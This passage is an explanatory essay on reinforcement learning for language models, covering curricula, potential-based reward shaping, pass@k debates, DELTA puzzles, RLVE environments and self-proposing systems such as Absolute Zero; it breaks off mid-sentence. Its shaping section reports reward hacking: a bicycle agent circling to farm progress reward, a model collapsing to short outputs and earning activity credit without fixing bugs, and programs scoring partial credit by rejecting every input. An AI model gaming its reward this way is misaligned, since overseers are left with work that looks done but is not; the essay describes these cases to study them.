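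This is hard because a learner that improves by small adjustments can't tell when it is getting closer. With 100 positions, there are about 10²⁹ possible choices of 50, and a guess that gets 49 of them right still predicts the answer no better than a coin flip.

The proof compares two ways of training. In one, the training data also include intermediate results, each of which depends on only a few earlier values, so the model learns many small calculations instead of one large one. A simple model can then reach any desired error rate with a number of updates that grows polynomially with d (for instance, as d² or d³). In the other, the model is trained only on the final answer. Its error rate then stays close to 50% for nearly every hidden rule unless the number of updates grows exponentially with d, which is impractical for long strings.

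So help can decide whether a model learns a skill at all, at least for this kind of training. But the theorem concerns learning from labelled examples, not RL, and parity is harder than most real jobs in that it gives no sign when an answer is nearly right. The difficulty comes from the learning method rather than a lack of information, since a short algebra program can recover the hidden positions from little more than d examples.

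The intermediate results also give away the whole secret, because writing them down requires knowing which positions matter. For a company, the equivalent is a skill that its experts already understand well enough to break into steps. The theorem doesn't show that scaffolding would help with a skill nobody understands that well.

### Where the idea of a curriculum came from

In 1993, the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a small neural network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial grammar. The network failed when he gave it simple and complex sentences together from the start, but succeeded when he began with simple sentences and gradually added complex ones. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues named this approach "curriculum learning" in 2009 and reported that it helped with recognising shapes and predicting words.

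In 1999, Douglas Rohde and David Plaut ran similar language experiments but found no advantage in starting small. In 2021, Xiaoxia Wu, Ethan Dyer and Behnam Neyshabur got nearly the same results from easy-first, hard-first and random orders on standard image-classification tasks. Easy-first order helped mainly when training time was short or many labels were wrong.

These results come from supervised training, where every example includes the right answer, so a hard example changes the weights even if no easier ones came before it. In RL with a pass/fail reward, a hard task contributes nothing until the model first succeeds at it, so the order of tasks can determine whether the model learns from it at all. The weak results for ordering in supervised training are therefore not good evidence against curricula in RL, and Elman's result isn't much evidence for them either.

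### How help can mislead

Extra rewards are risky because the model can learn to collect them without completing the task. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point, earning the reward each time it moved towards the goal.

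Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) show with a small example how rewarding progress can backfire. An agent loses 1 point for each move and gains 100 for reaching the goal. The trainer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. One move forward and one back now score (−1 + 3) − 1 = +1, so an agent that repeats this for long enough scores more than one that goes to the goal. If the trainer also takes away 3 points for each move back, the two moves score (−1 + 3) + (−1 − 3) = −2, the same as without the bonus.

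Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a theorem. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. A move from s to s′ then earns a bonus of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, the discount factor, is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With this bonus, every policy (way of acting) that was best for the original task is still best, and no new policy becomes best. The reason is easiest to see with γ = 1. Over a whole attempt the bonuses are (Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … and everything cancels except the last potential minus the first. A loop that returns to its starting state therefore earns nothing. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of bonus can make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the task.

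*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the guarantee holds only if the potential is zero at every state where an attempt ends. The classical theorem also requires the potential to stay fixed, but Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that many current systems revise their guidance during training.

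More importantly, the theorem concerns which behaviour is best and does not cover how soon a model will find it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested this in a simple grid game, where an agent that sees only its immediate surroundings must find the one gap in a line of lava. They tried two potentials that satisfy the theorem. Agents did no better with a potential based on the straight-line distance to the goal than with no help, but they learned faster with one based on the length of the shortest walkable path. A third group got a bonus for each step closer and no penalty for moving away, the same flaw as in the bicycle example, and the agents did not learn the task in any of the 20 runs.

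Computing the successful potential required a complete map, which the agent never saw, so using it came close to giving the agent the solution. The best potential is the total reward that an ideal player could still expect from each state, and anyone who could calculate that would have little need for training.

Even a bonus with the guarantee can do harm during training. Because the potential rises to zero wherever an attempt ends, an agent halfway across gets a bonus of about 0.5 for stepping into the lava and about 0.12 for its best step towards the goal. The totals even out over a full attempt, but an agent still acting almost at random hasn't learned that yet. With the straight-line potential, agents died in the lava more than twice as often early in training.

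When GRPO uses one total score per rollout and γ = 1, a bonus that satisfies the theorem adds the same amount to every total in a group, because all the rollouts start from the same state and end with a potential of zero. GRPO then subtracts the group mean, which cancels the bonus, so eight failures still produce no signal. This kind of bonus can help only if the algorithm assigns credit to individual steps.

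Partial credit for an unfinished pivot table does distinguish between failed attempts, because the theorem doesn't cover it. But it can also change which method scores best. Suppose a cautious method always earns three-quarters of the marks but never completes the table, while a bolder one completes it half the time and otherwise scores nothing. The bolder method averages 0.5 under either kind of scoring. The cautious one scores 0 under pass/fail but 0.75 with partial credit, which puts it ahead.

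Verma had a similar problem training a 14-billion-parameter model to fix real software bugs. With a pass/fail reward, the model's outputs shrank to about four tokens within 30 steps. Later versions added credit for steps such as writing longer outputs, running commands and changing the code. This eliminated the all-zero groups, and with other changes the final version ran stably for 146 steps. But the average reward stayed flat at about 0.18, and only about 5% of rollouts passed any test. Verma concluded that the extra credit had rewarded activity rather than fixing bugs. The reward was probably not the only cause, since there were only about 280 training tasks and the bugs may have been too hard for a model of that size.

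One of Verma's remedies for this kind of failure is to give the extra credit for formatting only when the answer is also correct. But this removes the help where the model needs it most, because if the model never gets the answer right, every attempt in the group scores zero again.

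## Can reinforcement learning teach a language model something it could not do before?

RL can only reinforce attempts that the model already makes, so it may never add an ability, and only make the model reliable at things it could already do occasionally. If so, new skills have to come from other sources, such as recorded expert work, and the decade of grinding that Patel asked about looks more likely.

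### The case that RL adds nothing new

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem, before and after RL. The maths models were mostly versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, plus an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Other researchers had already trained these models with GRPO, rewarding only a correct final answer. With one attempt per problem, the trained models scored higher. But as the number of attempts rose into the tens and hundreds, the base models overtook them on every maths benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Results were similar for programming and for maths problems with pictures.

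Yue and colleagues also ran their own training on 2,000 competition problems, with eight rollouts per problem. The share of training problems the model solved at the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. Raising the number of rollouts to 32 helped a little, but the base model still solved more problems when both models were given many attempts. The trained model's solutions also appeared to be ones the base model would often write itself, although this check covered only two problems.

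Imitation gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on long worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, scored well above its base model no matter how many attempts each was given. This suggests that demonstrations can teach a model new methods, while RL with a pass/fail reward only selects among methods the model already has.

Even so, RL would have a lot of room to improve the model's first-attempt score. After training with each of six popular algorithms, that score was still more than 40 points below what the base model reached in 256 attempts.

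### What 256 attempts can show

Pass@k at a large k can fall even as a model becomes more useful. Suppose a test has 100 problems, and a model solves each of them in 2% of its attempts. After training, it solves 90 of them in 60% of its attempts and never solves the other ten. Its first-attempt score has risen from 2% to 54%, but its pass@256 has fallen from 99.4% to 90%, and the untrained model scores higher whenever k is about 114 or more. Almost anyone would rather use the trained model. But the loss matters for further training, because the model can no longer learn from the ten problems it never solves.

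Some correct answers could also be lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME, an American maths competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random has about a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On the 2024 AIME, the base model had produced at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge. Guessing doesn't explain the programming results either, since a guessed program almost never passes a full set of tests.

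A pass@k of zero only shows that success is rare. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calculates that after k failures in a row, the true pass rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/k) at 95% confidence, which is about 1.2% for 256 failures. No number of failed attempts can prove that the true pass rate is zero, and Yue and colleagues concede that with astronomically many attempts even random text would contain the right answer. For training, it is more useful to ask whether successes come often enough to learn from within a realistic budget.

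### Would longer training help?

These RL runs may have been too short to settle the question. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do. There is some reason to doubt it, since pass@256 fell as training went on in their own run.

Researchers at the chip company NVIDIA tried much longer training runs in *ProRL* (2025). *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites this work as evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model something new, because the longer training extended what a model could solve on a type of letter puzzle that its base model did badly on.

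*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), by much of the same NVIDIA team, describes a similar effort in more detail. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 136,000 problems in maths, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, using roughly 16,000 GPU-hours. Average scores rose by 14.7 points in maths, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 on the logic puzzles.

Training for longer did not work by itself, though. When the NVIDIA team extended its first run unchanged, the model's score on programming problems dropped sharply. RL tends to make a model's answers more alike, which leaves GRPO with little to compare. The team kept the answers varied by sampling more randomly and by penalising the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself. It periodically replaced that copy with the current model and restarted the optimiser. Yue and colleagues may therefore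 have measured a weakness of common training recipes as much as a limit of RL.

Some of the 54.8-point gain on puzzles came from learning where to write the answer, because the starting model used the wrong format and the checker rejected even its answers to easy arithmetic. *Scaling Up RL* also doesn't compare the starting and trained models over hundreds of attempts, so it can't settle the dispute about pass@k. On several harder groups of puzzles, including games, the model often made no meaningful progress. The NVIDIA team thought the model lacked either basic reasoning skills or background knowledge, and suggested that it might need extra examples to imitate before RL could start.

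### Learning an invented puzzle language

When a model trains on such a large mixture of problems, it is hard to tell what it learned and which problems it learned it from. Sun and colleagues wanted a cleaner test, so they built a set of programming puzzles called DELTA. Part of it is based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape each one carries. They turned the game into a small text-based programming language and wrote new puzzles for it, so no model could have seen the language or the puzzles during pre-training.

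A program in this language is a network of nodes. Some nodes remove a colour from the front of the tape and send the robot in a direction that depends on the colour. Others add a colour to the end. In HAS, the family of puzzles they studied most closely, the factory must accept robots whose tape contains a certain sequence, such as green-green-red-blue-blue, and reject all others.

A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained on 742 HAS puzzles and tested on 100. Before training, its pass@128 on the test puzzles was 0%, so it had failed at least 12,800 attempts. Each training step used 48 puzzles, with 16 rollouts per puzzle.

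The model learned nothing from a pass/fail reward. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the share of test tapes that a program handled correctly. This score rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. Partial credit can be easy to earn without solving the puzzle. For example, a program that rejects every tape passes every test in which the tape should be rejected.

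Training worked when it started with partial credit and then switched to pass/fail scoring. For about 450 steps after the switch, under 1% of programs passed. Then the pass rate rose rapidly, and the trained model solved nearly all of the test puzzles.

Sun and colleagues call this jump "grokking", a word that researchers first used for small networks that memorise their training examples and only much later get new ones right. Here the training score itself jumps, so the cause may be different. The model may well have been improving throughout the plateau. Each step had 768 attempts, so even a 0.1% success rate would produce at least one success in just over half of the steps. A rise from 0.01% to 1% is a hundredfold improvement, but it looks like a flat line on an ordinary chart.

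That plateau lasted about 346,000 attempts, and anyone watching only the average reward could reasonably have stopped the run at step 300. Counting the rare successes would help distinguish a run like this from one that is truly stuck, like Verma's.

At least in this case, RL greatly extended what the model could do within any realistic number of attempts. Pass@128 rose from 0% to about 100%, the opposite of the pattern Yue and colleagues found. The model may have had the skill at a tiny rate before RL. If all the test puzzles were equally hard, 12,800 failures would put the pass rate below about 0.02% but would not rule out a rate above zero. Even so, the pass/fail run could not make use of whatever skill was there.

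A 14-billion-parameter model from a different family made the same kind of jump on HAS. So did the 4-billion-parameter model on another family of Manufactoria puzzles, though its performance later collapsed when training continued. But on PREPEND, a harder family, the partial score rose a little and then levelled off, while the pass rate stayed at zero.

Sun and colleagues also tried replacing partial credit with a curriculum. The model first practised on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families that were about equally hard for existing models. In REGEX, the factory has to recognise patterns in the tape. In COMPR, it reads the colours as a binary number and checks, for instance, whether the number is at least 27. The model learned HAS almost perfectly after practising on REGEX, but got stuck at a low pass rate after COMPR. HAS also involves finding patterns, so the intermediate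 family had to exercise a related method as well as be the right difficulty, and for many skills nobody has such a family available.

Two attempts to shorten the plateau had mixed results. When the trainers saved successful solutions and reused them later in training, the jump came earlier but the model took longer to reach its final level. Showing the model its failed tests and letting it continue also made the jump come earlier, but made training less stable.

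### When partial credit fails

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, got a much less encouraging result for methods that credit intermediate steps. The task was to write out the path from the centre of a star-shaped network to the tip of one particular branch, given a list of the network's connections. The network had ten branches, each about ten nodes long. A model that picked a branch at random and followed it without mistakes would be right one time in ten, but the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model they trained was never right.

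Ordinary RL and three published methods for tasks with sparse rewards never solved the task. Two of the three published methods score individual steps of the reasoning, and the third encourages the model to get at least one of several attempts right. All four methods did solve a small version with three short branches, on which the model started at about 20%.

The difference from DELTA lies in the source of the partial credit. In DELTA, each program runs on a set of test tapes, and a program that fails overall can still earn credit by passing some of them. VinePPO, one of the methods that Prakash and Buvanesh tested, instead estimates the value of a step by having the model finish the task several times from just before the step and several times from just after it. The step's credit is the change in success rate, so when every completion fails, both rates are zero and the step gets no credit.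 The method distributes credit more precisely across the steps, but only if the model sometimes succeeds.

The other step-scoring method uses a separate helper model for the completions. When Prakash and Buvanesh used helpers that could solve the task, about half of the steps or more received a non-zero score. The learner still failed, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters. They suspect that the helper's way of solving the task was too different from the learner's. But they had to write their own versions of several of these methods, so the failures on one small model are only moderate evidence against the methods. They also didn't test the closest equivalent of DELTA's partial credit, which would be a point for each correct node at the start of the path.

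A much simpler change worked. They made half of the training problems easier, with five branches of five nodes each, and kept the same algorithm and pass/fail reward. The model then learned the ten-branch version too.

Much easier problems didn't help, because the model learned shortcuts from them. When the problems had only two branches, it learned to check two and give up, and when each branch had only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly in the list. In both cases the average reward levelled off near 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the problems and none of the hard half. But mixing all four kinds of problem in equal parts worked, so the trainer didn't need to know in advance which kinds would help.

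One helper model, trained only on the five-branch networks, solved about 65% of the ten-branch ones. A second helper, trained on an even mixture of the two, reached about 85%. So the model could learn most of the skill without attempting the hard problem, and RL's main difficulty in this task was getting started.

### A few worked solutions at the edge

Cai and colleagues combined RL with a small number of demonstrations to train five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on competition maths problems. In each round, they first gave the model up to 256 attempts at every problem and recorded which attempt first succeeded. They then picked 20 to 43 problems near the edge of its ability, some that it solved only after dozens of attempts and some that it didn't solve at all. A teacher model wrote solutions to these problems, and the model was trained to imitate them. Finally, they trained the model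 with ordinary GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. After three rounds, each model had seen between 60 and 103 worked solutions in total.

On three maths benchmarks, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models. Plain GRPO, without the extra steps, lowered it by 0.5 points, which fits what Yue and colleagues had reported. But Qwen3-8B did better with plain GRPO on two of the three benchmarks, and the Llama model gained nothing on the 2025 AIME.

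A hundred worked solutions is very few by the standards of this field, but the method can require a lot of computation. Cai and colleagues used 1,948 training problems for the Qwen models and repeated the search for the edge with three random seeds, so a single round could take up to 1.5 million attempts before any training began.

The result calls for caution. The experiment compares the full method only with the base model and plain GRPO, so it doesn't show how much the worked solutions would have achieved on their own. Some of the starting scores are also strange. A newer model built specifically for long reasoning solved only 78.2% of the MATH500 benchmark in 256 attempts, while the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 95.4%. A tight limit on answer length, like the one that misled Verma, could cause the low score, in which case part of the gain might come from the model learning to finish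 in time.

Cai and colleagues also report that 226 of the 538 problems the base models never solved became solvable after training. (For one of the five models, the reported number of unsolved problems is 86, but the reported percentages imply about 53.) Some of the 226 would probably have been solved in a second batch of attempts without any training. If a model's true pass rate on a problem is 0.3%, it fails 256 attempts in a row 46% of the time, so a second batch of 256 would solve the problem more often than not. The rise in average pass@256 doesn't have this weakness, because it covers all the problems, not only those the base model happened to fail.

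### New skills from old ones

A model can do something new by combining things it has already learned. The other main part of DELTA tests this with programs that simulate bouncing balls. Sun and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model separately on six kinds of scene, including rotating containers, moving containers, gravity and several balls at once. The base model sometimes solved the simplest versions, so they used a pass/fail reward from the start, with no warm-up. The pass rate on the training problems barely changed for about 200 steps, then jumped to about 70%.

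DELTA then tested the trained model on scenes that combined two of these features, which it had never practised together. The model solved 60–70% of the scenes for some combinations, such as a moving container with gravity, where the base model had solved almost none. This is one of the clearer signs that RL on separate skills can produce a skill that nobody trained. But simulation code is unusually easy to combine, since a program can often handle gravity in one part and the moving walls in another. An earlier study of maths problems, with several of the same authors, found much weaker results for combined skills.

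The model's pass rate was near zero on special scenes in which the ball bounces back and forth in a perfectly repeating pattern. Sun and colleagues see this as a failure to discover a new kind of solution. They may be right, but a fully accurate simulator would handle a repeating path like any other, so the model's programs may have been approximations that worked well for ordinary scenes. The question also takes a different form, asking for positions at many moments, which may have caused some of the failures.

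Combining skills also makes it hard to tell a new ability from a more reliable old one. In the ten-step job described earlier, a model that gets each step right 30% of the time has a pass@256 of about 0.15% for the whole job. If RL only raises that 30% to 93%, pass@256 rises to practically 100%. By Yue and colleagues' test, the model has gained a new ability, although it could already do every step. Their experiments used single questions, and they mention the lack of longer interactions with an environment as a possible reason why RL found nothing new. The objection that RL only sharpens existing abilities is therefore weaker than it sounds for office work, where most tasks have many steps.

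### What the model already had

All of these models had relevant abilities before RL. The Manufactoria language was new to the 4-billion-parameter model, but each puzzle came with a full description of the language, including an example program. Pre-training and earlier fine-tuning had already taught the model to read a technical description, write code that follows it and reason about what the code would do. RL then taught it to use those abilities to solve a kind of puzzle. The NVIDIA model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions, and the network-search model could already follow short branches.

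The failures are consistent with this. Partial credit can guide a model from a poor program to a better one if the model sometimes writes a slightly better one by chance. If it never does, as perhaps happened with PREPEND, no way of scoring its attempts will help, and it needs either an intermediate task or somebody else's solution. If the model lacks a fact, such as what a macrophage looks like on one laboratory's slides, it is even less likely to discover it by trying.

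| Task | Pass/fail reward alone | What got the model there | What didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAS puzzles (Sun and colleagues) | Stayed at zero | Partial credit followed by pass/fail, or practice on pattern puzzles first | Partial credit alone, or practice on number puzzles |
| PREPEND puzzles (Sun and colleagues) | Not the bottleneck tested | No successful method reported | Partial credit |
| Ball simulations (Sun and colleagues) | Worked, from a low starting rate | No extra help | Training did not carry over to repeating paths |
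| Ten-branch networks (Prakash and Buvanesh) | Stayed at zero | Medium-sized networks in the mix | Three published methods, or very small networks |
| Competition maths (Cai and colleagues) | Pass@256 fell slightly | 60–103 worked solutions per model, with staged RL | Parts of the method not tested separately |

In the successful cases, the help took little human time. The Manufactoria tests already existed for grading, so giving partial credit only meant counting how many a program passed. The easier networks came from the same generator with smaller numbers. A model wrote the maths solutions. But all these tasks have exact graders, and programs can produce as many of the puzzles and networks as the trainer wants.

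### Do small models say much about large ones?

The largest model in these experiments had 32 billion parameters, and the most successful demonstrations used models with 4 to 14 billion. A 1,000-step DELTA run took about three days on 16 GPUs, and Prakash and Buvanesh limited each experiment to a day on four GPUs. Leading AI companies train far larger models with far more computation.

The positive results should carry over to larger models better than the negative ones. If a 4-billion-parameter model can go from no successes to nearly perfect with a little partial credit, there is no obvious reason why a much larger model couldn't do the same on a task equally far beyond it. Whether a method fails depends more on the particular model and budget. A larger model might start with a 1% pass rate where the small one had zero, and then it wouldn't need the help at all.

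Larger models have the same basic problem, because they also always fail at some tasks. When Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5, then one of the strongest models available, it had some success on the medium Manufactoria puzzles but none on the hard ones. Prakash and Buvanesh expect a larger model would hit the same barrier on a bigger network.

It is less clear whether the same remedies would work on the tasks where large models fail. A puzzle has a short solution, an exact test and easier versions that a program can generate, but a month-long client project has none of these. Training a small model on puzzles gives almost no information about how to break such a project into smaller tasks.

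## How much of a curriculum has to be designed by people?

In the experiments on puzzles and networks, people still chose the practice tasks and decided when to use them. Other researchers have tried to leave these decisions to the training process, first with games and robots and, several years later, with language models.

### Opponents that improve with the learner

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. Its developers gave it the rules of each game and a score for a win, a draw or a loss, but no human games to study. Before each move, AlphaZero searched through possible continuations, using a neural network to suggest moves and evaluate the resulting positions. The network started with random weights, and training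 adjusted it to predict who would win and which moves the search would settle on.

Self-play works as a curriculum because the opponent is always about as good as the learner. A beginner that played Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, would lose every game and learn nothing from the score. Against a copy of itself, it wins about half its games at any skill level. That pass rate gives the most signal, and nobody has to find easier opponents or decide when to move on to harder ones.

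*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, describes AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong. Before AlphaZero, developers built their best programs for one game at a time. AlphaZero beat Stockfish in a chess match, although it examined about 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish examined about 70 million.

Few skills have exact rules, an undisputed result and a natural opponent. Making a pivot table, for example, isn't a contest, so a model can't get challenges better matched to its ability just by playing against itself.

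Even when a model learns by playing against an opponent, people sometimes add more help. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes OpenAI Five, which learned to play Dota 2, a video game where two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. It trained by self-play on thousands of GPUs over several months. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, and it later won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public.

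OpenAI's researchers added a hand-written reward to the one for winning or losing, with points for things like collecting gold, killing opposing heroes and destroying towers. Self-play already produced plenty of wins, so learning could start without these points. But a match lasts around 45 minutes and contains thousands of decisions, and it is hard to tell from the final result which of them were good.

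### Widening the range of practice

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, trained a five-fingered robot hand entirely in simulation and then used it on a real cube. No simulator matches a real hand exactly, so engineers often vary friction, object size and other properties during training. The skill fails on the real robot if they vary these too little, but the hand never learns it if they vary them too much at the start.

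The OpenAI team automated this choice. Each property began at a single value, and the program regularly tested the hand with one property at the edge of its current range. It widened the range when the hand did well there and narrowed it when the hand did badly. For example, the simulated cube might start at 5.7 cm wide, then vary between 5.6 and 5.8 cm, and later vary by more. Akkaya and colleagues report that this made the skill carry over to the real hand much better.

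People still built the simulator, chose which properties to vary and set the thresholds. They also wrote a reward function that gave points for progress on each turn of the cube and deducted them for drops. A standard solving program supplied the sequence of turns for the Rubik's cube, and the network learned only to carry them out with the robot hand's fingers.

### Two routes to a diamond

Players of the video game Minecraft start with nothing. They need wood to make a pickaxe that can mine stone, a stone pickaxe to mine iron, and an iron pickaxe to mine diamonds. An agent that gets a reward only for the diamond has the ten-step problem from earlier, but with thousands of steps.

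Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, made the task harder still by having their agent use a mouse and keyboard as people do. Even when the agent is already facing a tree, collecting one log takes 60 attack actions in a row. If an untrained agent attacks half the time, it succeeds with probability 1 in 2⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion.

They therefore had contractors play the game while a program recorded their keypresses and mouse movements. From 1,962 hours of these recordings, a network learned to infer each keypress from the video before and after it, and it got 90.6% of keypresses right. The team then used the network to infer players' actions in about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the web, and trained an agent to imitate those actions.

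The model trained by imitation could chop trees and sometimes made a crafting table, averaging 0.19 an hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for obtaining items on the way to a diamond pickaxe. After this training, it could make diamond tools, which takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, a program that reached diamonds in Minecraft without learning from human play. It trains a network to predict what will happen after each action, then practises inside those predictions, 16 steps at a time, so it gets a lot of practice out of each hour in the real game. The same settings worked on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games and simulated robots, so nobody had to retune it for Minecraft. The other algorithms in the comparison got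 no further than the iron pickaxe.

The paper describes this as learning from scratch, with sparse rewards and no curriculum, which is true in that nobody scheduled any lessons. But the agent earned a point the first time it obtained each of twelve items in a game, from a log to the diamond, so it got partial credit for completing a sequence of subtasks. Minecraft's rules enforce most of the order, since the agent can't mine stone before it has a wooden pickaxe.

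The environment also made DreamerV3's task easier. The agent could craft an item with one command instead of dragging objects around with a mouse, and blocks broke faster than in the normal game, so it didn't have to hold the attack button for so long. DreamerV3's success shows that a list of twelve items, which anyone who knows the game could write in a few minutes, can be enough guidance for an agent in this easier version. VPT solved a different version, with a mouse and keyboard, so DreamerV3's success doesn't show that the 70,000 hours of video were unnecessary there.

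A later version of Dreamer, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), learned its own simulator of Minecraft from recordings of people playing, then practised only inside that simulator. Although it never played the actual game during training, it obtained diamonds, with a hundredth of the data that VPT's imitator had used.

### Choosing tasks by pass rate

For language models, the simplest automatic curriculum keeps the existing tasks and changes how often the model practises each one. The trainer can record the model's recent pass rate p on every task and draw tasks with probability proportional to p(1 − p), the variance described earlier. The model then practises tasks with pass rates near 50% most often and never practises those at 0% or 100%.

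Pass rates change during training, and a few attempts give a poor estimate of them. If the model passes a task 5% of the time, it will fail eight attempts in a row 66% of the time. The trainer could then record a pass rate of zero and drop a task that the model was about to learn, so it has to retest some of the tasks it dropped.

Another method filters tasks after the model has attempted them. *RLVE* uses a variant of GRPO called DAPO, in which the model attempts more tasks than the next update needs. The program discards every group of rollouts that all scored the same and continues until the batch is full. This needs no records, but it can waste many attempts. With groups of eight and a 2% pass rate, the model makes around 54 rollouts to get one useful group.

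Both methods run out of material. Once the model has mastered every task it can learn from, there is nothing left to choose.

### Four hundred adjustable exercises

The environments in *RLVE* avoid this by generating new problems at any level of difficulty. For sorting, level 0 is a list of about three numbers, and each further level makes the list roughly 10% longer. An environment has its own current range of levels, which moves up as follows:

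1. Training starts with level 0 only.
2. Each new problem comes from a randomly chosen level in the current range.
3. The program counts how many attempts succeed at the highest level, and waits until the model has tried at least eight problems' worth.
4. If at least 90% succeeded, it adds the next level. Either way, it resets the count.
5. The range holds at most four levels, so when level 4 opens, level 0 closes.

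This is more cautious than aiming for a 50% pass rate, since the model has already scored 90% on up to three of the four levels. Those levels are still of some use because, at a 90% pass rate, 57% of groups of eight contain at least one failure.

The range never moves back down, even if the model gets worse. The method also can't help much if the model fails at level 0, so whoever builds the environment has to make the first level easy enough. *RLVE* trained four models on 256 environments, and the highest level reached after 400 steps ranged from 0 to 12, which means the least successful environments hadn't got past their first level.

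The team compared this rule with fixed ranges of difficulty, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that practised sorting or multiplication. With levels 0 and 1 only, the model soon solved every problem and stopped learning. With levels 0 to 100, most problems were too hard to be useful, since the sorting formula makes level 100 a list of about 41,000 numbers. A fixed range of 0 to 20 was a fairer comparison, because it exactly matched the range used in the final test. The moving range did as well or better without that advantage.

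When all 256 environments were used together, the moving ranges again beat a fixed range of 0 to 20. But no environment had passed level 12 after 400 steps, so over a third of the fixed range was harder than any level the moving ranges had reached. A separate fixed range for each environment might have done better, but people would have had to find all 256 ranges.

The main experiment used all 400 environments and a successor to the small NVIDIA model that had trained on 136,000 problems. Further training on the old problems raised its average score on six maths, coding and logic benchmarks by 0.49 points in 3,600 GPU-hours. Training on the new environments raised it by 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU-hours. The model could therefore still improve, but because the new problems were both adjustable and unfamiliar, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from adjusting the difficulty.

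People picked the topics and wrote all 400 environments. They designed each harder problem to contain the easier ones. For instance, a model that can sort eleven numbers can also sort ten. They also looked for problems that are easier to check than to solve. To make a calculus exercise, a program generates a random function and differentiates it, and the model has to find a function with that derivative. The grader only has to differentiate the model's answer, so nobody needs a program that can solve the exercise.

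Each grader also has its own rule for partial credit. In sorting, the score for a list of the right length is the fraction of numbers in the right place, raised to the tenth power. A list with nine out of ten numbers in the right place scores about 0.35, and a list with five out of ten scores about 0.001.

The team tried having leading language models build the environments instead of people. These environments had ambiguous instructions, invalid or repetitive problems, and graders that couldn't handle unexpected answers. The models also struggled to invent problems that are easier to check than to solve.

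### Models that set their own exercises

Researchers have gone further and removed the human problem sets, which *LongZero* (2026) describes as happening in two steps. Earlier methods dropped the answers and rewarded a model for agreeing with its own majority vote or for being confident. Later methods also had a model write the questions.

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used one model both to propose programming exercises and to solve them. Each exercise involves a program, an input and the output. The solver predicts the output from the program and input, finds an input that would make the program produce a given output, or writes a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs. The process started from one program that returned its input.

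Python acts as the grader. It runs each proposed program to find the true output, and the system rejects programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give different results when run twice. The solver then attempts the exercise several times. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and otherwise 1 − s

An exercise that one attempt in ten solves earns 0.9, while one that no attempt solves earns nothing. This seems to push the proposer towards exercises that are barely possible, but it can't know the result in advance. If the true pass rate is p and the solver makes n attempts, the proposer's average reward is

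1 − p − (1 − p)ⁿ

The last term is the chance that every attempt fails, in which case the reward is 0 instead of 1. With eight attempts, the proposer's average reward is highest when p is about 26%, meaning that the solver gets the exercise right about a quarter of the time.

Absolute Zero raised the average score of the coding version of Qwen2.5-7B on coding and maths tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best earlier model in the comparison, trained on 57,000 problems selected by people, scored 48.6, but it started from the ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B. From that version, Absolute Zero reached 46.8, about the same as Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. So the model that wrote its own exercises came close to the one trained on human-selected problems when both started from the same base, and beat it when it started from a better one.

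Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did without Python as well. They made two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes maths questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer counts as correct. If a is the share of answers that agree with it, the Challenger's reward is

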